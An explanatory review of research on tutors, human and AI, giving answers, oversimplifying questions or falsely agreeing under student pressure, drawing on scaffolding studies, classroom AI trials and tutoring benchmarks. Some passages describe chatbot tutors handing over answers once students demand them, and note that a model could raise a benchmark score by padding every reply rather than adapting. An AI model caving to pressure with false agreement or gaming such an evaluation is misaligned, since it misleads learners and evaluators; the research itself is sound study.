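# What research on human tutors giving in to student pressure suggests for AI tutors

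## What is scaffolding, and when has a tutor given in?

Tutoring is teaching one student at a time, mostly by working through problems and questions together. The aim is usually for the student to be able to solve such problems alone later, so the tutor has to withhold the answer for much of the session. Psychologists have studied tutoring closely since the 1970s, and the tutors they observed often gave the answer, made the question so easy that the student could hardly get it wrong, or let a mistake pass. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are now used to tutor students too, and researchers have begun to count how often these models give away answers.

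Some of these lapses are responses to student pressure. Student pressure is anything a student says or does, or any circumstance they bring, that makes it harder for the tutor to keep giving help a little at a time or to keep correcting mistakes. Examples include begging for the answer, crying, staying silent for a long time, or having a bus to catch in four minutes. A tutor gives in when they stop doing either because of that pressure, although the student's learning did not call for them to stop. Applying this definition requires an account of what the student's learning does call for, and most researchers start with scaffolding.

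### Scaffolding and contingent support

Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do a task that is still beyond them, and the tutor withdraws it as they improve. The term comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), a study in which one tutor taught children aged three, four and five to build a wooden structure that none of them could have managed alone. The study lists six things the tutor did: catching the children's interest, simplifying the task, keeping them on course, pointing out the features that mattered, keeping frustration down, and demonstrating. Since the list includes simplifying and demonstrating, a tutor who makes a question easier or shows how a step goes may be scaffolding, depending on how much help the learner needed at that point.

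Contingent support is a rule for deciding how much help to give. In *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 keynote to reading teachers, Wood (2021) describes five levels of help, using a toy of 21 blocks that form a pyramid. At the first level, the tutor says something general, such as "you have a go". At the second, the tutor names something to look for, perhaps the next biggest blocks, and at the third, the tutor also points. At the fourth, the tutor offers a choice between two options, and at the fifth, the tutor does the step while the child watches. If the child fails after one level of help, the tutor immediately offers more. If the child succeeds, the tutor offers less the next time the same difficulty comes up. So a child who needed the tutor to point to a block should get only a spoken hint for the next one, then a general prompt, and eventually no help.

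Wood treats each move as a hypothesis about what the learner needs, and admits that the rule is much easier to state than to follow. The tutor has to remember how much help the last success took, and also has to resist stepping in. Wood calls this resistance self-inhibition and considers it a fundamental problem in teaching, because seeing someone fail at something you can do tempts you to help. Wood recalls a study in which toddlers who had learned to get cookies out of a tube helped other toddlers who were struggling with it, without being asked. If Wood is right, a student can put a tutor under pressure without asking for anything.

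The evidence for the contingent rule is weaker than its fame suggests. It rests largely on a 1978 experiment by Wood and two colleagues, which compared four ways of teaching the pyramid task and found a very large advantage for contingent help. The experiment had 32 children, eight to a method, as Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Its tutors followed the prescribed instruction about as closely as the original tutors (68.9% against 70%), but the children who received contingent help did no better on their own afterwards than the others. Smit told Hendrick that wandering attention at that age may be part of the reason, and did not want teachers to abandon scaffolding.

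Results from one construction toy and one age group cannot settle how to teach algebra to a teenager. But the failed replication does remove the best-known experimental support for the exact rule, so departing from it does not by itself mean a tutor has harmed anyone's learning. Wood had already conceded that nobody can say in advance how long a particular learner should struggle before getting help. Whether giving an answer too early harms learning is a separate question, which other experiments have examined.

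### Where a tutoring dialogue gives way

Knowing how tutoring conversations usually run makes it easier to see where a tutor can give in. *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) analysed 66 videotaped sessions of about an hour each, in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods and high school students tutored seventh graders in algebra. It found a recurring five-step pattern: the tutor asks a question, the student answers, the tutor gives brief feedback, the two improve the answer together, and the tutor checks whether the student has understood.

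In one example, the tutor asks what a factorial design is, and the student replies that it has two variables. The tutor says "uh-huh", then starts a fuller sentence about two or more independent variables and pauses after "one" so that the student can supply "dependent variable". The tutor asks whether the student sees that, and the student says "uh-huh". Classroom teachers normally stop after the third step, the feedback. Chi (1996), in *Constructing Self-Explanations and Scaffolded Explanations in Tutoring*, locates the scaffolding in the fourth step, where the tutor and student here complete the fuller sentence. That step typically takes five to ten turns.

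A tutor can make the question easier as early as the first step. Graesser and colleagues found that when tutors rephrased their own questions, the new version was systematically easier. One tutor asked how to define intelligence in order to measure it, then, without waiting for an answer, asked whether everyone agrees on what intelligence is, which needs only a yes or a no. The researchers presumed that tutors do this more when a student looks puzzled or bored, but they did not measure it. At the third step the tutor can let an error pass, and these tutors responded to wrong answers with approval more often than with disapproval.

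The fourth step gives tutors the most latitude. After a vague answer, the tutors tended to wait or say "okay" and let the student go on; they opened with a completely correct answer only 8% of the time. They stepped in quickly when an answer was plainly wrong. On questions that called for reasoning, the tutor's next contribution contained a partly or fully correct answer 81% of the time after an error, compared with roughly 60% after anything else. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a review of this research, VanLehn adds that novice tutors tend to cut the fourth step short and give a small lecture instead.

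The fifth step usually fails to catch what went wrong earlier. In 92% of cases, the tutors Graesser and colleagues studied just asked whether the student understood. The answers were nearly useless, because weak students said yes about as often as strong ones, and better students were more likely to admit that they did not follow. A tutor who has given in at the third or fourth step will therefore usually be told that the student understands.

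### Three forms of giving in

Giving in takes three forms. In answer-giving, the tutor states the solution or the step the student was meant to find. In question-narrowing, the tutor simplifies a question until the student can answer it without thinking. In false agreement, the tutor accepts a wrong answer that needed correcting, or is vague about whether it is wrong. All three can occur in a single lesson.

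A tutor writes 2(x + 3) = 14 and asks a thirteen-year-old to rewrite it without the brackets. The student writes 2x + 3 = 14. The tutor asks, "What is the 2 multiplying?" This is a fair hint because it leaves the student something to work out. The student groans that they have been doing this for half an hour. "Well, what's two times three?" the tutor says. "Six." The tutor asks for the whole line again. "I don't know where the six goes," the student says. "Can't you just tell me?" The tutor says, "It's 2x plus 6 equals 14, so x is 4," and the student copies this down. The tutor then sets 3(x + 2) = 21 as a check. The student, already packing up, writes 3x + 2 = 21 and says, "That's right, isn't it? Please say it's right." The tutor says, "Yes, you're getting there."

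"What's two times three?" is question-narrowing. The student needed to see that the number outside the brackets multiplies everything inside, and anyone who knows their tables can answer "six" without seeing that. The tutor then moves to answer-giving and supplies both the expanded line and the value of x. The last reply is kind, but it is false agreement, and the student leaves with the same mistake they made at the start.

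### The test, and why transcripts seldom pass or fail it

The tutor's words could also have been good teaching, though the discussion so far assumes they were bad moves made under pressure. For a student who has never met brackets before, "It's 2x plus 6 equals 14, so x is 4" is a demonstration, and a sensible tutor would follow it with a similar equation and say less. VanLehn describes tutors as ordinarily carrying out most of the steps while a student cannot yet do them, then handing them over and helping, then helping less.

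The two cases differ in whether the tutor would have made the same move if the student had not pressed. If the student in the invented lesson had been just as confused about brackets but had frowned quietly at the page, the tutor might have suggested putting x = 1 into both 2(x + 3) and 2x + 3, which gives 8 and 5, and asked why they differ. In that case, the tutor asked the easier question because of the groan, and so gave in. If the tutor would have asked for two times three anyway, it may have been poor teaching, but the tutor did not give in.

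The imagined student has to be just as stuck as the real one. An impasse, the point where a student is stuck, makes an error or voices uncertainty, gives the tutor information about what the student knows and also pressures the tutor to act. "I don't get it" does both. The test removes the pressure but keeps the information. Distress is harder to judge, because a student who is too upset to think may need an easier question for a while, and keeping frustration down was one of the original functions of scaffolding. A tutor who eases off for that reason is responding to the student's state but has not given in, because the student needed the change in order to learn.

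A transcript leaves out the tutor's reasons and often the tone of voice. When Graesser and colleagues went back to their videotapes, they found that about a third of the feedback that had looked neutral in the transcript was positive or negative. An "uh-huh" after a wrong answer may be false agreement or an invitation to keep talking. A tutor who passes over an error may have judged it trivial, or may be saving it for a review after the problem is finished; VanLehn reports both habits.

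Experienced teachers do not always agree about such moments either. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, mathematics teachers marked and discussed turning points in real online sessions. Where several teachers commented on whether a moment called for scaffolding, all of them agreed in 68% of cases. These teachers flagged over-scaffolding, which is help that takes away more of the thinking than the situation requires. This is a wider category than giving in. In one session, a student said they could do the next problem without help, and the tutor led them through every step anyway. That was too much help, but the student had not pressed for it. Counts of over-scaffolding, or of answers handed over, therefore include help that tutors give out of habit as well as help they give under pressure.

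Habit is a serious rival explanation, because most of the human tutors in this research had little training. Graesser and colleagues described the thirteen tutors they studied as unskilled. The high school students among them had an average of nine hours of tutoring experience, and the graduate students had never tutored the subject before. This is typical, since most tutors in schools are fellow pupils, slightly older students or adult volunteers. Zhang and colleagues used sessions from trained volunteers and from college students on a work-study programme. According to VanLehn, experts let the student do as much of the work as possible, while novices explain. A beginner who gives a pleading student the answer may therefore be acting mostly out of habit.

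### What an AI tutor is

An AI tutor is a large language model instructed or trained to teach, usually by chat. The cheaper way to make one is to write an instruction that the model receives before the conversation. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) built most of their tutors this way, giving each model the problem, the correct solution, and an instruction to guide the student with hints and never reveal the final answer. Developers may also train a model further, on examples of good tutoring dialogue or by having it tutor simulated students and rewarding it for helping without disclosing the solution. Some designs add a second model that checks each draft reply for the answer and a third that rewrites the reply if it contains the answer.

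Researchers in this field mostly measure answer leakage, the share of conversations in which the tutor reveals the solution. This measure covers answer-giving but not the other two forms. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, search each reply for the digits of the final answer, then have a model judge only the replies that match. The search would flag the invented tutor above at "x is 4". It would have found nothing if that tutor had stopped at 2x + 6 = 14, or had only agreed that 3x + 2 = 21 was right.

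AI tutors are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can replay the same moment in a session. Zhang and colleagues stop a real session at a moment that teachers have chosen and have different models continue from there, so the history stays fixed and only the tutor varies. The same method comes close to the test for giving in if researchers instead keep the tutor and the history fixed, replace the student's plea with a patient remark that shows the same confusion, and compare the replies. A model's wording changes from run to run, so they would need to repeat each version many times before concluding much from a difference.

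## When does giving the answer harm learning, and when does withholding it?

### Getting stuck first

Whether a tutor gives the answer before the student has tried the step or after a failed attempt seems to matter more than how well the tutor explains. *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (VanLehn, Siler and colleagues, 2003) analysed about 125 hours of conversation between two experienced physics tutors and 42 students from an introductory course at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student took a test, spent three or four hours solving five problems with a tutor's help, and then took the same test again. The tutor and student talked by phone from separate rooms while the tutor watched a copy of the student's screen, so the tutor could not teach through gestures or glances.

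The researchers designed the test to check one physics rule at a time. If a student missed a rule on the first test and used it on the second, they counted a gain, and they went back to each point in the session where the rule had come up. They did this for five rules:

- A massless object, such as a knot where strings meet, can be the body to which one applies Newton's laws.
- A body that is slowing down accelerates in the direction opposite to its motion.
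- Under constant acceleration, the distance covered is s = v₀t + ½at².
- Objects that move together can count as one body.
- Tilting the coordinate axes can simplify the equations.

They left the last rule out of the main count because the test required a version of it that the tutors had not taught. That left 95 cases in which a student had missed a rule at the start. In 62 of these, the student reached an impasse, and 33 of the 62 ended in a gain. In 14 cases, the tutor applied the rule before the student had a chance to, and 3 of those ended in a gain. In the other 19, the student applied the rule correctly in the session with no sign of doubt, but only 2 of those students could use it on the second test.

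Nobody assigned students to get stuck, so the difference might come from the rules themselves. Almost all the cases where the tutor went first involve the knot rule. But even within that rule, students who picked the wrong body were significantly more likely to learn it than the rest. Ability does not easily explain the difference either, since on every rule the students who learned it had started with about the same test scores as those who did not.

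The problem involving the rule about objects that move together was an accidental test of something close to question-narrowing. It asked for the acceleration of "the two-block system", which nearly gives away that the blocks should be treated as one. Sixteen students treated them as one without comment, and none of them used the rule on the second test. All six students who gained the rule had chosen wrongly or sounded unsure. The hint came from the problem's wording rather than from a tutor under pressure, but it should affect students in much the same way.

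Once a student was stuck, an explanation sometimes helped, depending on the rule and on what the tutor said. When students wrote a wrong equation for distance, 4 of 6 learned the rule if the tutor explained why their version was wrong, compared with 1 of 7 if the tutor only corrected it. With numbers this small, the difference is suggestive at best. None of the 8 students whose tutor derived the equation with calculus or algebra learned the rule, while half of the other 14 did. For the knot and the two blocks, no kind of explanation made a detectable difference. VanLehn and colleagues suggest that tutors let the student reach an impasse, then prompt for the right step and a reason for it, and explain briefly only if the student has tried and failed.

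Giving the answer before the student has tried anything prevents the impasse. So does false agreement, because a student who never learns of an error has no reason to think again. The Pittsburgh tutors pointed out every error that the students had not caught themselves, so the study has no figures on how much false agreement harms learning. A student who begs for the answer, though, has usually got stuck already, so the case against giving it is much weaker. In the invented algebra lesson, the student had already written 2x + 3 = 14. Explaining why the 3 needs multiplying too would have resembled the explanations that tended to work for the distance equation, whereas supplying only the corrected line resembled the corrections that mostly failed.

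### The assistance dilemma and the case for telling

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied computer tutors for school mathematics, called the general problem the assistance dilemma. Help can spare students the thinking that would have taught them something, but without it they may flounder, give up or spend the lesson on a misunderstanding. Both mistakes reduce learning, so it isn't safe for a tutor to always favor giving help or always favor withholding it.

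There is no general rule for how much help a tutor should give. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a wiki entry from a learning-science centre, connects the problem to the long debate between direct instruction and discovery learning. It argues that neither side will prove entirely right, and that researchers need to work out the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge. Wood's contingent rule was an early attempt to do this, but its large replication did not support it.

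The strongest evidence for giving the answer comes from worked examples, which are problems shown with every step of the solution. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, a comparison of several kinds of instructional support, cites many studies in which worked examples helped students learn, particularly students who knew little about the subject. The usual explanation is that studying worked examples demands less of a learner's limited mental resources than solving problems does. A beginner solving an equation has to keep track of the goal, the current line and several possible moves, which leaves little attention for why each step is valid.

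Giving students the answer can also help them learn when an AI does it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for the group without help. The difference in gains between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups was not statistically significant. Much of the help consisted of worked solutions, which most measures of AI tutoring would count as a failure.

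The physics study conflicts with this less than it seems to. Its students had already covered the material in class, and VanLehn and colleagues describe them as past the stage where a learner cannot solve a single problem. A student who has never studied forces on a string has little knowledge to use at an impasse and may gain nothing from being left there. Prior knowledge therefore explains much of the apparent disagreement, and it makes sense for a tutor to demonstrate new material but hold back once the student knows enough to work out the answer. The tutor still has to judge which case applies, and students often say "I don't get it" in both.

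### A chatbot that gives answers against one that gives hints

The best-known experiment on AI and answer-giving took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*), describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

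The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had its textbook and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. The third had GPT Tutor, the same model with a much longer prompt. It was instructed to ask for the student's work before helping, start with as little information as possible, and never provide the full solution. The prompt also included the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

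| Condition | Practice score (out of 1) | Exam score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores statistically indistinguishable from those of students who had no AI. Yet students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. A student's sense of being helped is therefore a poor guide to whether the tutor should have told them something.

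Besides withholding answers, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, which GPT Base did not. When the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these mistakes misled students. Students did no worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problem. Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although students who were following the working should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. Both patterns suggest that students copied the answers. The evidence is indirect, but if students did copy, a newer and more accurate model would still harm their learning.

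This experiment shows that giving answers can harm learning. It is weaker evidence about giving in to pressure, because the researchers had told GPT Base to follow the students' instructions, so it had no scaffolding to abandon. Withholding answers may also achieve little on its own. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did no better on the exam than students with a textbook.

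### Later trials

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest in GPT Tutor once they saw that it would not give them answers. The Turkish data do not fit this well, because students sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem than GPT Base, the number rose over the sessions, and they spent 13% more time with it.

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran their own trial in March 2026 with more than 6,000 students aged roughly eleven to fourteen in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. It comes closer than the Turkish study to the choice a tutor faces when a student is stuck. All the students used the same practice platform, with videos and exercises. Half saw a full worked solution after a wrong answer. The other half had an AI tutor that avoided direct answers and took them through the mistake in smaller steps. The researchers also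 required half the students, chosen separately at random, to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

Students with the AI tutor completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on it. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover, though recovery took more time. A week later, the difference was small. Among students who had to get three right in a row, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question matching that first exercise, a marginally significant difference. The AI tutor made almost no difference for students who could move on freely.

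A worked solution straight after a mistake did nearly as well as a guided conversation and left time for more practice. This agrees with the physics study, where giving the answer to a student who had already tried did not look especially harmful. However, the trial lasted only one class period, and students who get a solution after every mistake for a year might learn to stop trying. The three-in-a-row rule made students 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three correct answers in a row in the first exercise but did not improve their results a week later. The Turkish study also showed that practice scores can rise without a gain in learning.

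Other trials are more favourable to AI tutors but provide less evidence about withholding answers. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) reports better grammar learning in high-school English classes when guided sessions with GPT-4 replaced ordinary homework. The extra feedback could explain that improvement, whether or not the model withheld answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 students in five British secondary schools, where expert tutors supervised the model and could revise its messages. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* summarises four recent randomised trials and concludes that tutoring platforms with generative AI can produce learning gains. But FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion,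 Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work. These findings can all be true because they concern different tools and comparisons.

### When students ignore the scaffolding

Scaffolding can only work if the student responds to it. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined how often students respond in nine collections of tutoring chats, 9,490 chats by their count. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each turn on two measures. Chatbot Scaffolding runs from 1 to 5 and is higher when the tutor withholds the answer, addresses the student's specific mistake, asks guiding questions, gives minimal hints and stays on topic. Student Uptake runs from −1 to +1 and is high when the student answers the tutor's question or tries the suggested step, and low when the student steers the conversation elsewhere.

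Four of the collections are benchmarks, which developers use to test AI tutors or give them examples of good tutoring. The other five come from chatbots that real students used.

| Collection | Tutor and student | Chatbot Scaffolding (mean) | Student Uptake (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human tutors, simulated students | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human tutors, real and simulated students | 3.97 | 0.80 |
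| QATD2k | Human tutors, real students | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | Simulated tutors and students | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | Chatbot told to scaffold, real students | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | Chatbot told to scaffold, real students | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | Chatbot told to scaffold, real students | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | Chatbot with no such instruction, real students | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | Chatbot with no such instruction, real students | 1.41 | −0.07 |

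Real students followed chatbots less readily than the benchmarks suggest, except in CoMTA, whose chats were selected as examples of effective use. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

Neagu and colleagues suggest that students find it easy to dismiss a chatbot because no one is there to think them rude or incapable. The figures for QATD2k, where children worked with human tutors, fit this idea but cannot establish it, because the conversations also differed in other ways. The QATD2k tutors started the conversation and worked through school mathematics with younger pupils, whereas most of the chatbot users were university students who started the chat themselves and left when they liked.

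In the chatbot collections, more scaffolding went with more uptake, with a rank correlation of about 0.35 where the chatbot had instructions to scaffold and 0.31 where it did not. Neagu and colleagues call this link negligible, which understates it, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. To explain the rest, they look to the student's circumstances, such as whether the student wants to understand the material or just finish it. Education researchers call it instrumental help-seeking when a student asks for just enough help to carry on alone, and executive help-seeking when a student wants someone else to do the task. A request for the answer can be either. Neagu and colleagues argue that someone who has struggled for hours may need to be told the answer, and that another guiding question would only frustrate them.

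Low uptake does not always mean that a student is avoiding work. In an example from Neagu and colleagues' conference poster, a chatbot asks a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student asks whether a factoring method they already know would work instead. The student's reply scores −0.5, although many teachers would welcome it. The measure is also still rough. Two human raters who checked 282 chats agreed with the model's uptake scores 78.9% of the time on average, and their agreement with each other was only moderate. The results show that a tutor can withhold an answer without getting the student to think, but the researchers did not measure learning, so the results do not show how much is lost when that happens.

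### Judging whether help fits the moment

If the right amount of help depends on the student, a test that rewards every hint and penalises every answer will sometimes reward bad teaching. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for this. Their own benchmark, TutorMoments, which the Allen Institute for AI released as a preview in 2026, is based on teachers' judgements of what a tutor should do at particular moments.

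The 27 teachers looked for moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible or more demanding. A student who voices a misconception may need scaffolding, while one who keeps getting answers right may be ready for what the researchers call a push for rigor, such as explaining the reasoning, trying a harder problem or working alone. The benchmark uses 260 moments of each kind. An AI tutor takes over at each moment and speaks three times, with a simulated student replying in between.

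Another language model then judges what the tutor did. The tutor earns the point by scaffolding at a scaffolding moment or pushing for rigor at a rigor moment, and loses it at either if it over-scaffolds. Demonstrating a step or supplying part of an answer can therefore earn credit when a student needs that help, and a tutor that meets every difficulty with "What do you think?" would fail many of the scaffolding moments. The judge makes mistakes. On a held-out set of human sessions, it found about 68% of the cases where at least one teacher had noted over-scaffolding, and a teacher had also noted about 72% of the cases it flagged. No one has yet tested whether students learn more from tutors that score well.

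When told only to use everything they knew about great tutoring, the models mostly helped too much. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 over-scaffolded at 83% of the moments and pushed appropriately for rigor at fewer than 5% of those that called for it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 pushed appropriately at 21%, and the human tutors in the original sessions at 18%, though the human figure understates what tutors usually do because the teachers had been looking partly for moments when tutoring went wrong. When the researchers' instruction explained the trade-off between too much and too little help, the rate of appropriate pushes for rigor rose to 83% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 53% for GPT 5.5. Under the plain instruction, the models gave extra help without anyone having to beg for it, so much of it looks like default behavior rather than giving in to pressure.

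A model could raise its score without learning to tell the two situations apart, because the scoring allows a tutor to scaffold and push for rigor in every exchange. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each tutor's mix of moves changed between the two kinds of moment, with zero meaning no change. The human tutors and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 0.18. Opus's score on this measure barely changed when the fuller instruction quadrupled its success at rigor moments, while the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model from the same company, rose from about 0.14 to more than 0.3. By this measure, Sonnet adapted more to the student, while most of Opus's improvement seems to have come from asking students to do more in both situations.

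## Do human tutors give answers because they are short of time?

Some of the most detailed records of human tutors giving answers come from university programming courses. In large courses, the tutors are undergraduates who have already passed the course, and a student whose program does not work joins an online queue to see one. The student should learn, among other things, to debug, which means finding and correcting the errors in a program. A tutor can help the student look for the error, but it is usually quicker to say which line to change.

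Students in the queue put pressure on the tutor just by waiting, and a student whose assignment is due that night adds to it. A tutor who supplies the fix because of either pressure has given in if the student could have found the error with some help. This may still be a fair choice, because when the queue is long, ten short sessions might do more good than three long ones, even if each student learns less.

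### Recorded debugging sessions

In autumn 2020, the University of California San Diego taught online because of the pandemic, and tutors recorded their help sessions on Zoom. Krause-Levy, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Student-Tutor Interactions in Computing*, studied sessions from a beginners' course in Java programming and a course, usually taken later, on how computers run programs at a low level. From 902 recordings, they picked three at random for each tutor, replacing any that were not about debugging. Two tutors had only two suitable recordings, which left 82 sessions by 28 tutors in the beginners' course and 24 sessions by 8 tutors in the later one.

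| What happened in the session | Beginners' course (82 sessions) | Later course (24 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor gave the solution | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Student worked out the solution | 24.4% | 20.8% |
| Tutor helped the student debug | 15.9% | 4.2% |
| Tutor talked about how to debug | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Tutor asked a guiding question | 31.7% | 37.5% |
| Tutor asked no questions | 17.1% | 16.7% |
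| Student explained the problem | 39.0% | 45.8% |
| Tutor or student ran the code | 53.7% | 50.0% |

Krause-Levy and colleagues counted a tutor as giving the solution when the tutor stated the fix outright, for example by telling the student to change one symbol in a loop condition. The total includes some sessions in which the tutor had first guided the student most of the way. There cannot have been many of these, because tutors in the beginners' course gave the solution in 53 sessions and helped the student debug in only 13. At least 40 of the 53 solutions therefore came without any help in debugging.

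About a quarter of the sessions in the beginners' course involved a compile error, which means the computer cannot translate the program at all, often because of something as small as a missing bracket. It may be best for a tutor to point to the bracket rather than make the student search for it. But trivial errors do not explain how often tutors gave the solution overall, because tutors in the later course gave it almost as often, and none of their students came with a compile error.

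Inexperience is not a good explanation either. The tutors on the two San Diego courses had worked for the department an average of 6.6 and 5.3 times before, unlike the novices whom Graesser and colleagues studied. First-time tutors there also had to take a training course that told them not to give students answers.

Tutors uploaded their own recordings and may have left out the sessions they were least proud of. If so, the true rate of answer-giving was higher. The recordings also come from one university during a term of remote teaching, when tutors could not look over a student's shoulder.

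Krause-Levy and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why tutors gave answers. Tutors were helping fellow students, sometimes friends, and may have wanted to be liked. They may also have received the same kind of help when they took the course and assumed it was normal. Finally, they often had many students waiting, sometimes more than 60. Time pressure remains a hypothesis, however, because the researchers had no record of how long the queue was during each session and could not check whether tutors gave more answers when it was long.

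The recordings are consistent with tutors being short of time, but also with habit. A tutor in a hurry might well skip the guiding questions. But asking what a student thinks is wrong takes only a moment and can save time, and tutors in the beginners' course asked students to explain the problem in only 4 of 82 sessions. Nobody ran the code in about half the sessions, although the purpose was to find out why it did not work. Tutors who never learned to take these steps would skip them even when they had time.

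### What a long queue changes

Julia Markel, an undergraduate tutor, kept notes on how the queue affected her work. In *Inside the Mind of a CS Undergraduate TA* (Markel and Guo, 2021), she describes 69 sessions in a computer lab over nine four-hour Saturday shifts in early 2020. She wrote about each session as soon as it ended and reviewed the notes every week with a faculty adviser. Sessions lasted 22 minutes on average, and the lab usually had two to four tutors. At that pace, four tutors would need five and a half hours to see 60 students.

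Markel's account suggests that a queue has little effect until it gets very long. With few people waiting, she could go into depth. With three to five, she still stayed with a student for as long as it took, because other tutors could help the others. When the queue was very long, she felt intense pressure to work as fast as possible, and her help got worse. The end of a shift had a similar effect, since she had to decide whether to stay late.

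Lack of time made Markel more likely to explain than to ask questions. She also became firmer with students and put less effort into reassuring them. The clearest change was that, with a long queue, she felt she had to leave once the student had fixed the problem. Normally she stayed for a few more minutes, which she thought was when students were most ready to learn. Leaving early could matter a good deal for simple bugs, because she often hinted at the fix first and explained it afterwards. The student might then have working code without understanding why it worked.

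Markel tried not to give away code or touch a student's keyboard, and in her account a long queue did not change that rule. Her notes are therefore better evidence that time pressure shortens explanations than that it makes tutors give answers. She was also describing her own behaviour, and she was unusually experienced, in her sixth term as a tutor and already mentoring others. A tutor who found it harder to hold back might respond to the same queue by telling the student which line to change.

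But a tutor can keep a session short without giving the answer. Markel complains that the queue was strictly first come, first served, so a student who had barely started could occupy a tutor while a better-prepared student waited. She wanted to be able to give the unprepared student a quick nudge and send them off to try something. Partly for this reason, some instructors at San Diego limit how long a tutor may spend with each student. The tutor is supposed to suggest the next debugging step, such as printing a variable's value, and then move on.

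Suggesting a next step can take as little time as giving the solution, so lack of time cannot fully explain why tutors give answers. Tutors may also give the solution because the student wants to leave with a working program, or because they believe their job is to fix the program.

Some tutors seem to see giving answers as part of their job. Villegas Molina, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Undergraduate Computing Tutors' Perceptions of their Roles, Stressors, and Barriers to Effectiveness*, interviewed ten tutors from early computing courses. The tutors said they were stressed by the number of students waiting, too little time to prepare, frustrations with other tutors, students' behaviour and skill levels, and the feeling that they had to read a student's mind. They described their role as supporting students' learning and checking their understanding, but also as identifying or providing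 solutions. A tutor who sees the role this way may give answers even when no other students are waiting.

Interviews have another weakness. In *Exploring Undergraduate Computing Tutors' Pedagogical Practices*, Ciego, Steiert and Kapoor (2026) point out that tutors seldom describe breaking the rules in interviews, although researchers who watch tutors often see them do it. When tutors did admit to it, they blamed long queues, unprepared students or their own limited grasp of the problem. Ciego and colleagues suspect that tutors are reluctant to admit to discouraged methods in front of their employers. It is also easier for tutors to blame a queue than to admit that they didn't understand the student's code.

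In a study by Ciego and colleagues, two undergraduate researchers observed 52 sessions with seven tutors in late 2024. Tutors explained something in 42 of the sessions and asked questions in 41. In 16, they took over the student's keyboard or mouse at least once, and in 6 they edited the code themselves. They tended to step in quickly when a bug looked simple. They also took over more often when a program did something unexpected, especially if they had just sounded confident about the fix.

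These tutors do not seem to have been rushed. The researchers observed them for 37.5 hours, or about 43 minutes per session, so the tutors either had spare time between students or spent plenty of time with each one. The figures cannot be compared with those from San Diego, because these tutors were volunteers and taking over a keyboard is not the same as giving the solution. But the figures do show tutors doing the student's work for reasons that have little to do with other students waiting.

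### What students want near a deadline

Students can be short of time too. Lim, Krause-Levy and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 students from a data-structures course at San Diego for *Student Expectations of Tutors in Computing Courses*. Most said they would learn more if a tutor guided them to the solution instead of giving it to them, but many still wanted the answer when an assignment was almost due. One student preferred to think a problem through when there was time, but wanted the tutor to give the answer when there wasn't. Another would rather skip gaps in their basic knowledge than get a bad grade, and called this "really pathetic".

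The students also disagreed about what counts as giving the answer. Lim and colleagues break debugging into stages, from understanding what is wrong and why, through finding where it happens, to working out a fix and writing the exact code. Some students thought a tutor had given the answer by showing them where the problem was, while others counted only the exact code. Most did not count any part of identifying the problem as part of the answer.

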